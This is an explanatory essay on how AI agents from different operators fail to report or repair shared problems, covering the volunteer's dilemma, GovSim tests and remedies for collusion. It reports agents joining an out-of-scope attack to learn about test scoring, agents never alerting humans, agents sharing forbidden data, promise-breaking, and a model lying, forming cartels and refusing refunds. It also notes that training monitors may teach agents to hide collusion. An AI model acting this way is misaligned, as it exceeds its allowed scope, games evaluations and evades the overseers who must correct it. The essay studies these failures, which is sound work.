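In *A Pragmatic View of AI Personhood*, Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues (2025) imagine an agent that earns enough to pay its own server costs and keeps running for years after its owner dies. If it causes harm, there may be nobody to sue. They suggest giving such agents some of the legal duties of a person, without first deciding whether the agents are conscious. Their model is maritime law, under which a court can arrest a ship and sell it to pay a claim when its owner is out of reach. A court could similarly seize an agent's money or "arrest" its software.

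The main objection to giving agents legal status is that companies could avoid liability by running a risky business through an agent with almost no money. Mukherjee and Chang, who oppose personhood for AI, note that Idaho and Utah have already ruled it out. Also, a ship is valuable and exists in one place, while an agent may have an empty account and copies on several servers. A court may be able to order a bank to freeze an agent's money, or a hosting company to shut down its software, without giving the agent any legal status.

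Roman law offers a possible way to limit the abuse. According to Mukherjee and Chang, a master who gave a slave a fund to manage was liable for the resulting debts only up to the fund's value, but he was fully liable for deals he had ordered. A booking platform could likewise admit an agent with no known owner only if someone deposited enough money to cover the damage it might do. If an operator is later identified, the deposit shouldn't limit what that operator owes.

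## Why agents and operators may fail to help, and what changes that

A court can't make anyone send a warning in time, even though it can make an operator pay. Suppose ten companies' agents use the same booking platform, and all ten notice that it sometimes sells a seat twice. One report, which takes $100 of staff time to write, would get the fault fixed. If nobody writes it, each company loses $1,000. The report is worth its cost to every company, but each would prefer that another company wrote it.

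### The volunteer's dilemma

The sociologist Andreas Diekmann analysed this problem in 1985 and called it the volunteer's dilemma. One of N parties has to act, and a party that acts loses c. If nobody acts, each party loses b, which is more than c. The parties choose at the same time without communicating. Since they are all alike, suppose each does nothing with the same probability, q.

A party will leave its choice to chance only if both options cost it the same on average. Acting costs c. Doing nothing costs b if the other N − 1 parties also do nothing, which happens with probability q^(N−1). Therefore:

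- c = b × q^(N−1)
- q = (c/b)^(1/(N−1))
- the chance that nobody acts is q^N = (c/b)^(N/(N−1))

The table shows the results when c/b is 0.1, as it is for the booking companies.

| Parties | Chance that a given party acts | Chance that nobody acts | Chance that two or more act |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 90% | 1% | 81% |
| 3 | 68% | 3.2% | 76% |
| 10 | 23% | 7.7% | 70% |
| 100 | 2% | 9.8% | 67% |

*Fact-Finding in Social Networks* (2025) explains that in a larger group, each party is less likely to act, and it is also less likely that anyone will. A second problem, shown in the table, is that two or more parties usually act. This does little harm if they all send a report, but it is expensive if they all pay a refund.

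The chance that nobody acts never rises above c/b, so reducing what a volunteer gives up can help more than shrinking the group. *Coopshift* (2026) uses a three-player version in which a volunteer gives up between 12.5 and 87.5 per cent of the benefit. By the formula, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from about 4 to 82 per cent over that range.

These figures assume that every party knows about the problem, faces the same losses and cares only about its own, and that one action is enough to solve it. If success instead increases gradually with effort, a larger group may do better or worse. In experiments, people volunteer less often in larger groups, as the theory predicts, but contrary to the theory, larger groups usually don't fail more often.

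Naming one responder removes the uncertainty. The named company knows that nobody else will write the report and that silence would cost it $1,000, so it spends the $100, and the other nine can leave the report to it. *Coopshift* notes that the stable outcomes in which nobody chooses at random have exactly one volunteer. Naming a responder selects one of these outcomes. It also lowers the companies' total expected cost from $1,000, when they leave the choice to chance, to $100. If they take turns as the responder, each pays $10 on average instead of $100.

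*Responsibility Gap and Diffusion in Sequential Decision-Making Mechanisms* (2025) calls a way of making decisions "diffusion-free" if it never leaves two agents responsible for the same outcome. A list of responders comes close if the duty passes to the next responder after a deadline, as with the traveller's refund.

Naming a responder isn't enough if helping is more expensive for it than doing nothing. The airline loses almost nothing if the traveller never gets her hotel night back, so it has little reason to spend an hour of staff time helping her. She needs the airline to be penalised for doing nothing or paid for helping.

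### GovSim and later tests

A single volunteer can't protect a shared resource, because every party has to hold back. *Cooperate or Collapse* (Piatti et al., 2024) describes a test of this called GovSim. For up to 12 simulated months, five copies of one language model share a fishery, a pasture or a river that pollution can spoil. Each month they decide how much to take and then discuss it.

In the fishery, the lake holds up to 100 tonnes of fish, and whatever the agents leave doubles by the next month. Each agent can therefore take 10 tonnes a month indefinitely. If each takes 12, the stock falls to 80 tonnes, then 40, and runs out in the third month.

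Even the best model kept the resource going for the full year in fewer than 54 per cent of runs. Agents that couldn't communicate overused it by 22 per cent. Piatti and colleagues suggest that the models failed to work out the long-term effects of taking too much. When the researchers prompted the agents to consider what would happen if everyone acted as they did, the resource lasted four months longer. But *Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (2025) quotes the prompt, which also told each agent the largest amount that everyone could safely take. The improvement may have come from that number rather than from concern for the group.

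Those results come from 2024 models and are weak evidence about current ones. Researchers still use GovSim, but often with older models. For example, *Relational Priors as Convergence Pressure in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran it with GPT-4.1, Qwen-3 and Llama 3.3.

*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (2026) tests a newer version in which five agents can vote on rules, penalise large catches, move resources between members and expel a member. When fish were plentiful, these powers raised the share of runs in which the whole group survived by 22.5 percentage points. Rules can stop agents from wasting resources, but they don't settle who should go without, and the advantage disappeared when the fishery couldn't feed all five.

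The original GovSim also gives every agent the same role and rights, as *Bosses, Kings, and the Commons* (2026) points out. Operators rarely have such equal roles and rights. A booking platform can shut out a traveller's assistant, but the assistant has no similar power over the platform.

Communication helps less if agents don't keep their word. *Cheap Talk, Empty Promise* (2026) reports that leading models readily break public promises when they benefit from doing so. In one of its games, five diners split the bill equally. An expensive dish gives $10 of enjoyment and costs $8, while a cheap one gives $5 and costs $2. If all five order the cheap dish, each gains $3. If one switches to the expensive dish, that diner gains $6.80, but if all five switch, each gains only $2. Promising to order the cheap dish doesn't change these payoffs. Similarly, an agent's promise to leave a booking alone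 doesn't change what the agent could gain by breaking it.

### Whether agents correct or report each other

Few controlled tests have measured whether agents report one another. *The Bystander Effect in Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026) studies a related weakness, that agents reason less independently under peer pressure, but it doesn't test whether they would report a peer. In Barrak's pipeline, later agents corrected few of the errors that reached them. But agents do sometimes correct each other, as when Doug warned Mira about a suspicious request in the two-week live test.

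The attack on Hugging Face left a much larger record. One agent recognised that the attack was out of scope but continued, reasoning "task impossible, peers doing it". Wijk and colleagues used AI agents to classify the motives of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, allowing several motives per agent. They classified 97 as wanting information about the scoring program, 25 as following another agent's assignment or a division of labour, and 21 as wanting to help their peers. No category covered simply copying others, so these figures don't show how often agents joined because others had.

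A search of about 1,300 transcripts found only three to six agents that considered alerting a human, and none did. Some reasoned that reporting wasn't their task. Others saw no easy way to report and didn't look for one. One of these wrote, "We can notify? No user." An agent that found a private key in the logs called for urgent containment, but it posted the call on the agents' own message board.

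A few agents did restrain themselves or others. One judged the activity malicious and stayed out. Another asked the board whether it could email the owner of a private dataset to request access, but dropped the idea after a third agent vetoed it as social engineering (deceiving people to get into a system).

These agents often made sacrifices to help others in the group that was doing the damage, so the volunteer's dilemma doesn't explain the silence. Some gave up their own chance of passing the test so that others could learn how the scoring worked, and Wijk and colleagues noticed no free-riding.

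Wijk and colleagues delegated most of the work of reading the transcripts to GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models that took part in the attack, and couldn't rule out errors or deception in its analysis. The transcripts also come mainly from agents that had used the message board, so they can't show how agents without an interest in cheating would have reacted to it.

The cause of the behaviour is open to interpretation. Anderson, who works at the Cooperative AI Foundation, infers that misconduct spread from agent to agent, although he says the strength of this effect is unclear. He suggests that agents already inclined to cheat may have taken their peers' conduct as an excuse, which may also explain why, as far as he knew, none tried to report or stop the others. This is plausible, but testing it would require showing the same message board to agents that hadn't been trying to cheat.

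OpenAI trains its models to share work through an official collaboration tool, and it believes some of them extended this habit to improvised channels when the tool was switched off. In one training run, agents became much more likely to share data they weren't supposed to. The two explanations are compatible, since training could make agents cooperative and the message board could then give them something bad to cooperate on.

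Operators could tell agents that reporting other agents' misconduct is part of the job and give them a way to contact a person. This would address two of the reasons the agents gave, though nobody has shown that it would have worked here. False reports are also a risk, as the made-up tip to the Philadelphia police shows. It would be safer for an agent to send its report, with the relevant log entries, to its operator's staff, who would check it before contacting anyone else.

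### Why operators stay silent

Reid and colleagues say that misaligned incentives cause new failures once several organisations share an environment. For example, they can discourage reporting. Suppose the airline finds a fault in its agent that will cost it $20,000 and other companies $1 million. If reporting the fault would cost the airline $50,000 in legal fees and lost business, it loses less by keeping quiet. The ten booking companies each had something to gain from a report, but here almost all the gain goes to others.

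Operators may be reluctant to report incidents because a frank report can become evidence in a lawsuit. Reporting can also hurt their reputation, since a company that searches its old logs and discloses five incidents may look worse than a competitor that never searched.

Companies also want to protect confidential information. Wijk and colleagues included more than 100 passages of the agents' raw reasoning in their private report to OpenAI, but OpenAI limited the public version to 30 to protect its intellectual property. In their account of the investigation, they stand by their conclusions but say they knew their work might discourage developers from inviting outsiders in future, and that this affected some drafting and editing decisions. So investigators who rely on voluntary access have reasons for caution too.

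Competition law can discourage companies from sharing information with rivals, particularly about prices. In 2014, the US Justice Department and Federal Trade Commission said that properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats was unlikely to raise competition concerns. That helps two airlines that want to compare a security flaw, but it helps less if their pricing agents caused the harm, because the logs needed to explain it may contain future fares. Rather than exchange those logs, the airlines could send them to a neutral investigator who shares only the cause.

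### Four remedies

| Remedy | How it changes the choice | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Binding contract | Breaking a promise costs more than keeping it | Known parties and proof of a breach |
| Mediator | A third party decides who acts | Trust, and power to act for each party |
| Monitoring with graduated penalties | Repeated misconduct becomes more expensive | Reliable detection and someone able to punish |
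| Protected reporting | Reporting costs less | A recipient that the reporter trusts |

The ten booking companies could sign a contract that requires a named responder to cover each of the other companies' $1,000 loss if it knowingly stays silent. The responder would then risk $9,000 in payments to save $100. The computer scientists Christoffersen, Haupt and Hadfield-Menell have proved that, in games where everyone can observe everything, every stable outcome is best for the group if the players have a wide enough choice of binding contracts. They also found that contracts improved cooperation among simple learning agents in simulations. Real operators can't observe everything, and it may be difficult to prove that a company knew about a fault. A contract also can't bind the agent of an operator who hasn't signed it.

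A mediator makes a decision for everyone who delegates it. Suppose the booking platform offers to pick one of the ten companies at random to write the report, but only if all ten join. If one refuses, the platform has none of the other nine write a report. The company that refused must then spend $100 on a report or lose $1,000, whereas joining would have cost it $10 on average. Joining is in its interest, so no company has to trust another's promise. The evidence for mediators comes mainly from game theory and simulations. This arrangement relies on a threat to leave the fault unreported, which would be unacceptable if customers were losing money in the meantime.

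People have long used monitoring with graduated penalties to manage shared resources. In *Governing the Commons* (1990), the political scientist Elinor Ostrom studied communities that had shared fisheries, forests and irrigation systems for generations. She found that the lasting ones usually monitored their members and punished a first offence lightly and later ones more severely. A platform could similarly slow an agent after its first violation and suspend it after the third, so that an honest mistake wouldn't shut out a customer. Ostrom's cases aren't experiments, and the communities often had other advantages, such as members who knew each other. The self-governing version of GovSim, which tested language model agents, offers some support, but those agents could also vote, share resources and expel members, so the penalties may not have produced the gain.

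The best-known example of protected reporting comes from aviation. In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain near Washington after its crew misunderstood their clearance to approach the airport, and all 92 people on board died. Six weeks earlier, a United crew had narrowly avoided the same accident. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning didn't reach TWA.

The United States set up a confidential reporting system soon afterwards. Pilots were reluctant to confess mistakes to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which could punish them, so NASA has run the system since 1976. NASA removes names from the reports, and the FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the pilot reports it within ten days. The waiver doesn't cover accidents or crimes.

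The system has received more than two million reports, so protection clearly persuades people to come forward. The number of accidents this has prevented is harder to establish, since aircraft and training improved over the same period. The reports also don't measure how common a problem is, because people choose what to report.

In a commentary for SC Media, two founders of AIUC, a company that insures AI agents, propose a similar system with anonymous reports and a standard way to describe what failed. Anonymity will be harder to provide than in aviation, since a detailed account of an unusual incident may identify the company. Anonymous reports also can't replace telling the victim. The traveller needs to know whose agent cost her $900, so the protection should cover the lessons sent to other operators without limiting what she is told or her legal claim.

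### When cooperation becomes collusion

A price-fixing cartel needs members that keep their promises, notice cheating and punish it. Agents that get better at joint repairs may therefore get better at fixing prices. The remedies carry the same risk, because sellers could use a mediator to set prices, or graduated penalties to punish a member that offers discounts.

Training agents to resist exploitation doesn't avoid the problem. Anderson reports that after Anthropic trained Claude to resist exploitation by other agents, the model lied, formed illegal cartels and refused to pay refunds in Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation of competing businesses. Anthropic attributed this partly to that training and partly to training on business tasks. The behaviour disappeared when Anthropic left out both kinds of training for Opus 4.8, but that doesn't show how to train agents to resist exploitation without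 causing this behaviour.

To reduce the risk of collusion, a booking platform could let agents exchange messages about duplicate bookings, stops and refunds, but not about future prices. Agents can still match prices without messages, as in Anthropic's pricing game, so the platform also needs a way to detect collusion.

*Mapping Human Anti-collusion Mechanisms to Multi-agent AI Systems* (2026) proposes adding agents whose job is to detect collusion. Some would trade alongside the others and earn a bounty for each report that an overseer confirms. Others would only observe, or disturb the market to see whether suspicious coordination continues. Bounties can backfire. If the bounty is $500 and the penalty for collusion is $200, two agents could stage a conspiracy, report it and share the profit. The platform would have to keep the bounty below the penalty and look for agents that repeatedly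 report the same partners.

Competition authorities already use a related method against human cartels. Since 1993, the US Justice Department has guaranteed immunity to the first company that reports a cartel before an investigation begins, if it meets certain conditions. Applications rose from about one a year to about one a month. The offer works partly because each member fears that another will report first. Copies of one model tend to make the same choice, so this pressure may not work on them. It therefore makes more sense to offer immunity to the operators, who would also pay the fine.

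Anderson warns that adding an AI monitor during training may teach agents to hide collusion if colluding still earns them a high reward. Keeping some monitors out of training would help, because agents would get no practice at fooling them. Removing the profit from collusion wherever possible would also help. For example, a platform could make sellers refund customers the extra money they earned by colluding.
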